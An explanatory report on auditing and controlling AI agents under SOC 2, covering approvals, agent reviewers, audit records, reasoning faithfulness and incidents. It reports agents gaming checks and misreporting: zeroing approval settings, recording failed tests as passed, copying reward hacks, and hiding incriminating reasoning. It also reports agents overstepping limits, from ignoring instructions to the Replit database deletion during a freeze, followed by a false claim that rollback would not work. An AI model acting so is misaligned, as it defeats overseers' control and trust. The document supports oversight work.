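Short-lived tokens make revocation easier. A database that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept the token until it expires, but if tokens last five minutes, the login service can end access within that time by not issuing new ones. A key with no expiry date works until someone cancels it. METR's three-day limit for removing leavers' access is reasonable for a person who has handed in her laptop, but an agent that runs every night could delete records three more times before the limit expired.

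## What counts as approval of an agent's action?

The agent deletes two million session records that the company had promised to keep. Dana, who is responsible for the database, then decides that the agent's deletions need approval. Under CC8.1, the company can choose the form of approval, and Dana has three main options, each with its own written control. The times below are rough guesses.

| | A person approves each action | A person approves a rule and software enforces it | A second agent approves each action |
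| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control as written | "An engineer other than the requester approves each agent command that alters production data before it runs." | "Agents may delete only session records more than 365 days old. The database gateway rejects all other deletions. The database owner approves any change to this limit." | "A review agent with its own account, which cannot alter data, approves or rejects each deletion before it runs." |
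| Main criteria | CC8.1 | CC8.1 for approving the rule, CC6.1 and CC6.3 for the limits on access | CC8.1, and CC6.3 for segregation of duties |
| Time | 30 seconds a request, plus hours of waiting at night | A day to write and test, then almost none | A few seconds a request, plus several days to set up and test the reviewer |
| Usual failure | The engineer clicks without reading | The rule is too broad, or someone switches it off | The reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent |

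### Do people read what they approve?

If an agent makes 200 approval requests a day and an engineer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 100 minutes a day, a pace few engineers keep up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which let them allow or block a command. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone isn't proof of carelessness.

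Anthropic also paid for an experiment that measures carelessness more directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers coding work in a practice environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so an engineer guarding her own customers' data might do better, but even engineers who refused four times as often would miss nearly half of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

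For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61 per cent, among the 105 who closely checked most or all of their agents' code. It was 70 per cent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent among the others. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. The sample isn't representative, but people are more likely to understate how often they skip close review than to exaggerate it.

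Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports partly to user review. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. Similarly, an engineer who reads "delete sessions older than 90 days" learns less than one who reads "delete 2,000,000 records, including some that we promised a bank we would keep".

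People seem to think harder when they review a whole piece of work than when they review each step. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger. Still, Dana would probably get more thought from an engineer who approves one plan each afternoon than from one who approves 40 commands.

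She also has to decide who counts as a second person. When Ana approves a change she asked an agent to write, she is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but she is reviewing her own work if the agent counts as her tool. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) shows that independent review has become more common with agents if they count as authors, but has sharply declined if they count as tools. For segregation of duties, it is safer to treat the agent as a tool. Otherwise Ana could put any change she liked into production by asking an agent to write it and then approving it herself. GitHub has a similar rule for its own coding agent and doesn't count the requester's approval towards the required reviews (Manji, *Who Approved This?*, 2026).

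### What does a recorded approval prove?

If an engineer clicks "approve" one second after the request appears, the approval will pass an auditor's usual checks on the approver's name, the time and the approved version.

At Bashi AI, a London start-up preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an approval recorded under a person's name may have been an agent's decision. Manji, the technical lead, examined the 263 pull requests that engineers and agents merged into the main code between 3 and 16 October 2026, excluding a bot's routine updates. A pull request is a proposed code change that waits for review before it is merged. All 263 had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, and nobody recorded which were which. No auditor has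 assessed this evidence yet, but Manji expects an auditor to read those approvals as Manji's own.

To show that a person exercised judgement, a company needs evidence that a reflexive click wouldn't produce:

- the request as the approver saw it, including its expected effect;
- what she did before deciding, such as running the query on a copy of the data or asking why the cut-off was 90 days;
- her refusals and the corrections she asked for;
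- proof that the approval came through a channel the agent can't use, such as a touch on her own hardware key.

One of Bashi's engineers describes a review that would meet this standard. The engineer ran a test in an agent-built change five times and saw it fail three times, although the company's automated checks had passed it. The time between request and approval is weaker evidence of review. Approving a 40-line script in one second suggests that the approver didn't read it, but a ten-minute delay may only mean that the approver was away.

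Planted requests would provide the most direct evidence. Like Anthropic's vendor, the company could occasionally display a dangerous command that wouldn't run even if approved, and count the refusals. If an engineer refuses all 20 planted commands in a year, the company can be 90 per cent confident that she misses fewer than about 11 per cent of similar ones. SOC 2 doesn't require such a test, but an auditor would learn much more about the engineer's judgement from the results than from 1,200 recorded approvals.

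### Approving a rule in advance

With a rule, Dana can make the decision in advance, when she has time to think. She sets the limit, a colleague checks it against customers' contracts, and the gateway applies it at 2 a.m. CC8.1 allows this, as it does for other classes of routine change, and an auditor can test the gateway's setting instead of sampling individual approvals. The main drawback is handling exceptions. If the disk is still full after the agent has deleted everything the rule allows, someone has to get up and deal with it.

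Unlike an engineer's mistaken approval of a single deletion, a mistake in a rule also repeats, so a wrong cut-off causes wrongful deletions every night until someone notices.

Rules also tend to become too broad, because each interruption gives people a reason to widen them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command, or any Python program, which is nearly as permissive.

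Bashi's rule was sensible, but its agents could get around it, mostly because they worked through an account that could change it. On 29 September a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. An auditor who inspected the setting that afternoon would have found nothing wrong. On 1 October another script read a summary instead of the required test's result and recorded four changes as passing. Three had failed the test, and no test had started on the fourth before it was merged. Dana should therefore make sure that neither the agent's account nor any account the agent can borrow is able to change the gateway's limits.

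An approval rule also has to cover every place where approval matters. On 14 October a Bashi agent merged seven changes in 58 seconds into side branches (working copies of the code), which the approval rule didn't cover. The merges broke no rule, and the combined change went through the normal approval before it reached the main code. The gap would have been more serious if the company had released software from those branches.

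An agent can break an instruction that nothing enforces. In August, a Bashi agent told to research and report merged two changes anyway. Of the 45 standing corrections the company wrote for its agents, 35 had no mechanism to enforce them. Dana can tell the agent never to delete recent records, but she needs the gateway to block those deletions.

### Approval by a second agent

Agents already do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among agent-written pull requests with any recorded review, agents alone reviewed 57.63 per cent and people alone reviewed 8.08 per cent. Both took part in the rest. People may also have read some changes without leaving a comment. GitHub now lets administrators authorise its AI reviewer to approve pull requests as well as review them, though the setting is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve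 pull requests*, 2026).

CC8.1 doesn't explicitly require an approver to be a person, so a review agent could approve the deletion of old session records, provided that someone with authority gave it that role and is accountable for how it performs. But the agent couldn't authorize a new account under the AICPA's definition of authorization, which concerns granting access and involves a person.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for such an approver. Auto mode uses a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each risky action. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to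 tidy up a pull request doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the pull request's history. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, and Anthropic says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because an agent can write a persuasive case for a bad deletion. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, because a hostile document there could mislead both the agent and its reviewer. Any company that sets up a review agent should consider doing the same.

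Language models, like people, review commands better when they know what the commands will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives an automated approver a report of the effects, and then keeps or undoes the result. On one benchmark, 6.7 per cent of outcomes were harmful with Caper, against at least 14.8 per cent with each of six existing systems. When the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the command used, the figures were 7.8 per cent and at least 35.3 per cent. Dana could test a deletion this way on a copy of the database, but the method is harder to apply to actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

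### Do two instances of one model satisfy segregation of duties?

The deleting agent and the reviewing agent may well run on the same model. One product can already both write and review a change. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by Copilot's cloud agent.

Companies separate duties partly to limit what any one party can do alone, and two instances of the same model can achieve that. The review agent must have its own account and be unable to delete anything, and the deleting agent must be unable to change the reviewer's instructions. No one person should be able to edit both agents' instructions either, because someone like Ana could then in effect make and approve any deletion she likes. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for documents that companies supply to AI agents. The software prevents anyone from approving a version they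 wrote.

Companies also separate duties to get a second opinion. Two instances of the same model are less dependable for this because they had the same training and probably share many blind spots. If the deleting agent doesn't connect session records with the bank's contract, a reviewer with the same information may not either. Giving the reviewer a list of the company's retention promises could help more than switching it to a different model.

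Two instances of one model can satisfy a control that requires separate accounts, and an auditor could reasonably accept them for routine, reversible actions. For a permanent deletion, the company should add a fixed limit or human review, because the second instance's agreement is more like a repeated test than a colleague's approval.

### Reviewers in a team of agents

Two studies from November 2026 tested agents that review or build on one another's work. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents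 had to choose between safety and savings. Each team had a manager agent and eight coding agents that each built one part of the program. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap ranged from about 1 percentage point with the model Sonnet 4.6 to about 59 with Mythos Preview. The researchers then required a reviewer agent to approve each coder's part. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything, with ordinary instructions and with instructions about safety. None of these reliably closed the gap. The gap closed when the manager wrote down the safety requirements beforehand and one coder became the safety lead, who could change any part of the program.

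In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to try the finished program on real data, or to fix the harm when they found it. This may explain the gap, since these differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of it. They explained much less on a second task, building a program that recommends news articles.

These results apply best to a large production change that several agents build in parts, because each part can pass review while the whole does harm. They apply less well to a single deletion, where the reviewer can consider the entire action and compare it with a fixed limit. The study also covers only Claude models, and its agents faced a deliberate conflict between two goals. Dana could still apply the remedy by writing the retention promises into a document that both agents receive. She could also make the reviewer responsible for protecting customers' data as a whole,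 with the power to stop the run.

In the other study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments on cheating with 20,111 agents, about 80 per cent of them on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report the fault. Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94 per cent did when they could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

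In one experiment, a reviewer agent running the same model as the workers reviewed 172 cases of cheating and approved only one. This is good evidence that a model can catch misconduct by other instances of itself. But the cases stayed in a record that other agents could read, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated too.

Reviewing a production change is usually harder than this reviewer's task, because the instructions said exactly what was forbidden. The agents were also solving puzzles, not working on a live system. Models differed greatly as well. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

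The effect of the shared record is more likely to carry over, because coding agents often read earlier changes. If one agent gets a change approved by weakening a test, later agents may copy the method. A company should therefore count both the forbidden changes its agents attempt and those the reviewer stops. It should also correct mistaken approvals where other agents will see the correction. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

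### Which changes to an agent need testing and approval?

An agent in production is itself part of the company's system, and most changes to it count as changes to software or procedures under CC8.1.

| Change | Does CC8.1 call for testing and approval? | A useful test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | Yes, as a change to software | Repeat past tasks several times, including some in which the agent should refuse or stop |
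| Edited system prompt | Yes, as a change to software or a procedure | Repeat the tasks that the new wording could affect |
| Added tool | Yes, as a change to software, and CC6 covers the access that comes with it | Try the new tool in combination with the old ones |
| Wider permission | Only if the company defines new access as a change, but CC6.3 calls for authorisation in any case | Run the agent on a copy of the database and see what it does with the extra access |

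Companies should test a new model version thoroughly even if it does better on general benchmarks. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of performance on another. Baker Tilly advises companies to use formal change management for model updates, retraining and architecture changes. This advice is not part of the criteria, but it fits the wording of CC8.1.

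The system prompt contains the instructions that an agent receives with every task. Because it is ordinary text, staff may edit it casually. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Agents without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Those agents also worked in a team, so the sentence wasn't the only difference. The company can approve a spelling correction quickly, but it should test any edit that could change what the agent does.

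A user's request for a single task is not a change to the agent, just as a customer's order is not a change to a shop's software. Notes that some agents save for later sessions are harder to classify. If the agent later follows a note as an instruction, the note works like part of the system prompt, and the agent has changed its own procedures by writing it. The company could let agents save facts freely but require a person to approve new instructions.

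A new tool can be dangerous in combination with the tools an agent already has. An agent that can read customer records may be safe until someone connects it to email, which lets it send those records to anyone.

Wider permissions matter more for an agent than they usually do for a person. An engineer who gains access to ten more tables mostly carries on with her job, but an agent chooses its steps from whatever its account allows, so it may start using the extra tables right away. A careful company would therefore test the agent with the new access, even if its definition of a change doesn't require that.

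### When the supplier makes the change

Some companies' software requests a model by a general name, and the supplier can put a new version behind that name without the company doing anything. The company can't approve a change it doesn't know about, but it did choose to use a name whose model can change, and CC8.1 covers that choice. If the supplier offers fixed versions, the company can pin one and have its own staff test and approve each upgrade. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) describes a system that pins both model and data versions and can trigger a new evaluation. The system does not independently validate the model, so the company would still have to do that.

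If the supplier offers no pinned version, the company has to rely more on the risk assessment criteria in CC3 and the vendor criteria in CC9. It could run the same 50 test tasks every morning and suspend the agent's permission to delete if the results get worse. The tests would detect a bad change only after it arrived, but perhaps before the agent's next overnight run.

A supplier can also change how approval works. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on several plans, including its Team plan, would start in auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands that users previously approved themselves. The change didn't affect customers who had pinned a different default, and Enterprise customers could still choose for the time being. If a company on the Team plan had told its auditor that an engineer approves every agent command, but nobody had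 pinned the setting, that control could have stopped operating on 14 August without any action by the company's staff. An administrator could have prevented this by pinning the setting in advance, and the auditor could then have tested that setting.

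## Can an auditor test what an agent did?

An auditor can usually establish whether an agent was authorized to make a change if she has records that the agent couldn't alter. Establishing why the agent made the change is much harder.

In this fictional example, an agent called records-agent corrects customer records in a software company's production database. Dana, who is responsible for the database, has approved standing rules that let it fix mismatched postcodes and merge accounts that share a name and an email address. For anything else it needs a ticket from the support staff. From January to June it makes about 20 changes a day, 3,600 in total, including six that no rule or ticket allowed.

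### The odds of finding six changes in 3,600

If the auditor inspects a random sample of 25 changes, the chance that it includes at least one of the six is:

1 − (1 − 25/3,600)^6 ≈ 0.04

So she has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing a perfect record. A sample of 60 would give her only about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, she would have to inspect about 1,400 changes.

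An auditor has to find the failures before she can judge how much they matter. In one of these six, the agent merged the accounts of two unrelated customers, who could then read each other's invoices. One failure in 600 might be a good rate for a team of people, and the auditor could reasonably have called it immaterial if all six changes had been harmless.

### Matching every change

Software can compare all 3,600 changes with the rules and tickets in minutes. Auditors already test some financial data this way, and EY notes that traditional audit analytics often cover every transaction.

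For each change, the matching program looks for a standing rule that covered it at the time. If there isn't one, it looks for an open ticket about the same customer.

| Result | Changes | What staff find when they look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches a rule | 3,412 | Nobody looks |
| Matches a ticket | 164 | Nobody looks |
| Matches neither | 24 | 19 have a mistyped ticket number; 5 were outside the agent's authority |

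Staff read 24 changes and find five of the six. The sixth is among the 164 that matched a ticket. A support specialist had asked for a new delivery address, and the agent changed the address but also raised the customer's credit limit. The program checked only that the ticket concerned the right customer. A stricter program would compare the fields the agent changed with the fields the ticket named, but that works only if staff fill in a form instead of writing requests like "please sort out Mrs Okafor's account".

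If the company uses a language model to interpret tickets like that one, the match is itself an AI's output. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how COSO distinguishes "reliance" on AI from lesser uses. Management relies on an AI if it approves accounting entries solely because the AI has matched them to documents, but not if the person responsible repeats the match and documents the review. BDO considers general IT controls, such as those on access and changes, significantly more important when management relies on the AI. An auditor in our example should also repeat some of the matches by hand, including some that the model accepted.

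The full comparison depends on four things:

- The list of changes has to come from the database's own log and cover every account the agent could have used. If the agent borrowed an engineer's login in March, those changes won't be among the 3,600.
- The company has to keep old versions of its rules, with dates. Otherwise the auditor will be judging February's changes by June's rules.
- The agent must not be able to open or edit tickets, because it could then authorise its own changes.
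- The matching program has to work. The auditor can give it a dozen changes that should fail and see whether it flags them all.

Even then, the comparison can't find a change that was authorised but wrong. A father and son with the same name and a shared email address would fit Dana's rule for merging accounts, so the program wouldn't flag the merge. The comparison also doesn't cover anything the agent only read. As Goli points out, several permitted steps can combine into an outcome that nobody intended.

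### The full record of one change

To check a single change properly, the auditor needs more than a line in the database log. On 21 April the agent makes change 2,214, and the company keeps this record of it:

| Field | Entry | Source | Could the agent alter it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Ticket 8841, from Chen in support: new delivery address for customer 50317 | Ticket system | No |
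| Agent identity | records-agent | Login service | No |
| Model version | Model B, fixed version of 3 March | Gateway to the model's supplier | No |
| Prompt version | 14 | Deployment system | No |
| Material read | Ticket 8841 and the customer's email, opened at 14:06 | Tool server | No |
| Stated reason | "The customer confirmed the move by email" | **Agent** | Yes |
| Tool call | Change the delivery address of customer 50317 | **Agent** wrote it; database gateway recorded it | Not after sending it |
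| Policy decision | Allowed under policy version 7 | Database gateway | No |
| Result | Succeeded at 14:07, one record changed | Database | No |
| Summary | "Updated one address" | **Agent** | Yes |
| Reviewer | Dana, 22 April, 09:40: compared with the email, correct | Review tool, through Dana's own login | No |

The fields the agent can't write to are stronger evidence than its summary because they don't depend on the agent being right. If a faulty command changed 40 addresses instead of one, the agent's summary might still read "Updated one address", since the misunderstanding behind the command could also affect the summary. The database would still show 40 changed records. A hostile instruction hidden in the customer's email could also affect both what the agent did and how it described it. Agents have given false reports in real incidents.

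The gateway's copy of a tool call is strong evidence of what the agent asked for, but it doesn't verify any claims the agent makes in the request. If the agent adds the note "approved by Dana", the auditor needs a record of Dana's approval from another system.

An auditor should test the "No" entries in the last column, for example by asking an engineer to try editing the ticket and the logs with the agent's own credentials. Some of the strong fields also have limits. For example, the model version is a label from the supplier, and the company can't inspect the model it refers to.

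Goli recommends much the same record. A policy layer, separate from the model, should make each authorisation decision and record it with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. Goli would accept a lighter record for an agent that only summarises public documents. Companies can't assume that their tools will produce all this. KPMG suggests asking to what extent, "if any", logs of key actions are available for agents in financial reporting.

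### What can the auditor run again?

Re-performance works well for ordinary software. In *Black Box Testing AI Systems* (December 2025), Ben Burkett of the audit firm Linford & Co explains that auditors of rule-based systems can recalculate an item and trace its inputs, but that AI often doesn't produce consistent results. A March 2026 article from the same firm adds that the same input may give a different output, especially when a supplier introduces a new model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that a model's answers and self-explanations can both vary between runs on the same input.

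Suppose the auditor restores a copy of the database as it stood on 21 April and gives the agent ticket 8841 ten times. In eight runs the agent changes the delivery address, in one it changes the billing address too, and in one it asks Chen a question. These runs help estimate how often the agent strays, but they don't show what it did on 21 April, and they wouldn't even if all ten had the same result. The auditor may not even be able to recreate the conditions, because the supplier may have withdrawn the model or the agent may have saved new notes since.

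She can, however, re-perform the controls around the agent, which are ordinary software.

| Control | Test | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission check | Run all 3,600 recorded requests through the policy versions in force at the time | A decision differs from the one in the log |
| Block on forbidden commands | On a copy of the database, use the agent's credentials to try to delete a table and read payment details | A command succeeds |
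| Alert | Send a harmless forbidden command to the live system and time the response | Nobody responds within the company's limit |

In our example, the permission check gives the same 3,600 decisions as before, including "allowed" for all six bad changes. The gateway therefore worked as the engineers built it, but they had built it to check only that a request carried a ticket or rule number, not whether the ticket was open or concerned that customer. The fault is in the control's design, so it affected every change in the period, although the agent exceeded its authority in only six.

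To test a block on an action such as deleting a table, the auditor should try several routes to the same result, because an agent that can't delete the table directly might run a script that deletes it. As with any automated control, a successful test in June covers January only if the settings stayed the same.

### Are the agent's reasons evidence of why it acted?

The agent's stated reason for change 2,214 was that the customer had confirmed the move by email. The auditor can check that the email exists and that the agent opened it, but neither proves that the email caused the change.

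Researchers have studied a similar problem in chains of thought, the text that many models write before they answer. They call this text faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A common test is to ask a multiple-choice question and add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model picks that answer, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

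A model's written reasoning often doesn't acknowledge hints that influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young ran the test 41,832 times on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

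It matters which text the company keeps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares models' reasoning with their final answers in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A company that keeps only its agent's final messages could lose more than half of this kind of evidence. However, Young searched for keywords such as "professor", and that word can appear in a model's output without any statement that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

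Hint tests may also make models look less faithful than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a hint can shape a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. Mentions of the hint rose sharply as the researchers sampled more runs, which suggests that the models had often used the hint without mentioning it. The evidence is not especially firm, because the automated judge that looked for mentions was unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones.

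The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from testing whether they help predict what a model does next. For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted each model's decision in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

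(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70 to 79 per cent, the score would be 30 per cent, because accuracy gained 9 of the possible 30 points. The models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women and explained that it would not take active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men.

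These were one-off decisions rather than changes to a live database. An agent's stated reasons may also be less informative when the job is simple. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of written reasoning to task difficulty. A model hardly needs to reason to correct an address, so its stated reason may have had little to do with the change.

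Sensible reasoning doesn't guarantee a sensible action either. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looks for cases in which a model's reasoning describes a risk and the model makes the forbidden tool call anyway. An auditor can usefully search the reasoning for such warnings but shouldn't treat a cautious explanation as proof that the agent acted cautiously.

Outsiders can't easily check how faithfully a particular model's stated reasoning reflects its actual reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish and found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Developers also have reasons to withhold the raw reasoning, such as stopping competitors from training models on it, so a company's log may contain only a summary of it.

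The auditor should treat an agent's stated reason as she would an employee's answer to a question, as a lead to check against other evidence. If the tool server has no record of the agent opening the customer's email before the change, the stated reason is unsupported. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) suggests this failure is realistic. It tested ten combinations of models and the software that runs them, and reports that agents may carry on with an action even when researchers withhold the decisive evidence for it. The paper notes that its records show the support an agent could see, but not what the agent relied on internally.

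The auditor doesn't need to know the agent's reason to report a deviation, because a change outside the agent's authority is a deviation whatever caused it. Knowing the cause helps her decide what else to test. Suppose all six bad changes followed tickets marked "urgent". The company could run similar tickets on a copy of the database, 50 with the word and 50 without. If the agent exceeded its authority on 11 tickets with the word and one without, that would be much better evidence of the cause than anything the agent wrote.

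### If the model changes during the period

On 1 April the company replaced Model A with Model B. The agent made about 1,800 changes in each half of the period, but one of the six bad changes came before that date and five came after it. Model B may be less reliable, but the difference could also be due to chance. If the two models were equally reliable, at least five of the six bad changes would fall in the second half about 11 per cent of the time.

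The auditor can still reach a conclusion about the gateway for all six months, provided its settings didn't change. She can't do so for the agent's behaviour, because fifty good trial runs in February are evidence about Model A only. She should use the model version in each record to divide the changes into two populations and test each one. If the company relies on the model itself to refuse certain requests, changing the model on 1 April also replaced a control.

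Upgrading a model can also weaken a control that nobody has changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If a company's monitor reads its agent's reasoning, alerts could fall after an upgrade because the agent behaves better, because its reasoning reveals less, or both. An auditor couldn't tell which from the number of alerts. Comparing every change with the rules and tickets could help, because that test doesn't use the reasoning.

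KPMG asks how a company would identify a shift in an agent's behaviour if nobody had tracked changes to the agent. If our company didn't record the model version, it couldn't divide the 3,600 changes by version, and any conclusion about the agent's behaviour over the whole period would depend on assuming that the model had stayed the same.

### Assurance on controls or on output?

LBMC's *Navigating the Unique Risks of Generative AI with SOC 2*, with content from Andrew Stansfield, states that auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around an AI but not on its output. This position is common, and at least one writer has wrongly attributed LBMC's sentence to April 2026 guidance from Linford & Co, another audit firm.

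Linford & Co's article, *AI as Supply Chain Risk*, says an AI black box can be audited, but "Not fully", because the AI's reasoning is too complex to know. Linford & Co therefore recommends auditing what surrounds the AI, including how the company monitors results and responds to anomalies. An auditor can accept this limit on auditing the AI's reasoning and still test all 3,600 changes, since she doesn't need to know how the model chose a change to see whether a ticket allowed it.

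LBMC's *Can We Truly Audit AI?* argues that an auditor cannot obtain reasonable assurance about an AI's output because the output can vary. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence that a statement is complete, accurate and free from material misstatement. The auditor could, however, confirm that the company protects the prompt from tampering and that people reviewed the output as the company's rules require.

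This argument holds for output that nobody has checked yet, but not for the agent's past changes, which are fixed. The database recorded each change, and the auditor can compare it with a clear standard. People's work varies too, and auditors still give opinions on accounts that people prepared.

An auditor needs a standard for judging the agent's output. An auditor can verify that "the agent changed only the fields that the ticket named," but not that "the agent wrote a helpful summary," unless the company first defines "helpful" in a way that different people would apply consistently. Schellman's *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) says that financial statements need a correct answer every time, while an AI often gives its best guess. An auditor can still test a guess if there is a correct answer to compare it with.

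LBMC is right that an auditor who signs a SOC 2 opinion doesn't vouch for each result the system produces. The same is true of an ordinary payroll program, so the limit comes from the type of examination, not AI. If management stated that records-agent had stayed within its authority in all material respects from January to June, an accountant could in principle examine that statement in a separate engagement. She would need the complete log, the old rules and the tickets, and would have to decide how much the six exceptions mattered.

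An AI's output can itself be a control, as when a second agent approves each change. To test whether that control worked, the auditor has to examine the second agent's decisions, including those on the six bad changes.

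## What have real incidents shown about controls on agents?

In most of the well-documented incidents involving AI agents, the agent could access more than its task required. In several, it also treated an instruction as permission to do something nobody had asked for. Only two of the six cases below, at Replit and Amazon, involved services that customers were using. The other four come from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Three happened wholly or partly in testing, and the fourth happened during coding work inside OpenAI.

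### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app and keeping its database on Replit, a service where people write and run software with an AI agent's help. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had told it to show him every proposed change first. The agent deleted the whole database, which held executives' contact details.

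Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The agent therefore had access to the live database during development, and its only restriction was Lemkin's instruction to leave the data alone. This was mainly an access control failure under CC6.1 and CC6.3. The freeze was a form of change control under CC8.1, but nothing enforced it.

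Lemkin was working with the agent himself and announced the loss on 18 July. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work. A user might have believed the agent and given up on data that could still be recovered.

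Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also improved its rollback system and started building a planning-only mode, where users can discuss changes without the agent making any. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction and, unlike planning mode, doesn't rely on users remembering to use it. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a review of what had happened.

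### Amazon's 13-hour disruption

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers in one region could not use Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report.

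Those people said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve a problem on its own. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that AWS did not require peer review at the time.

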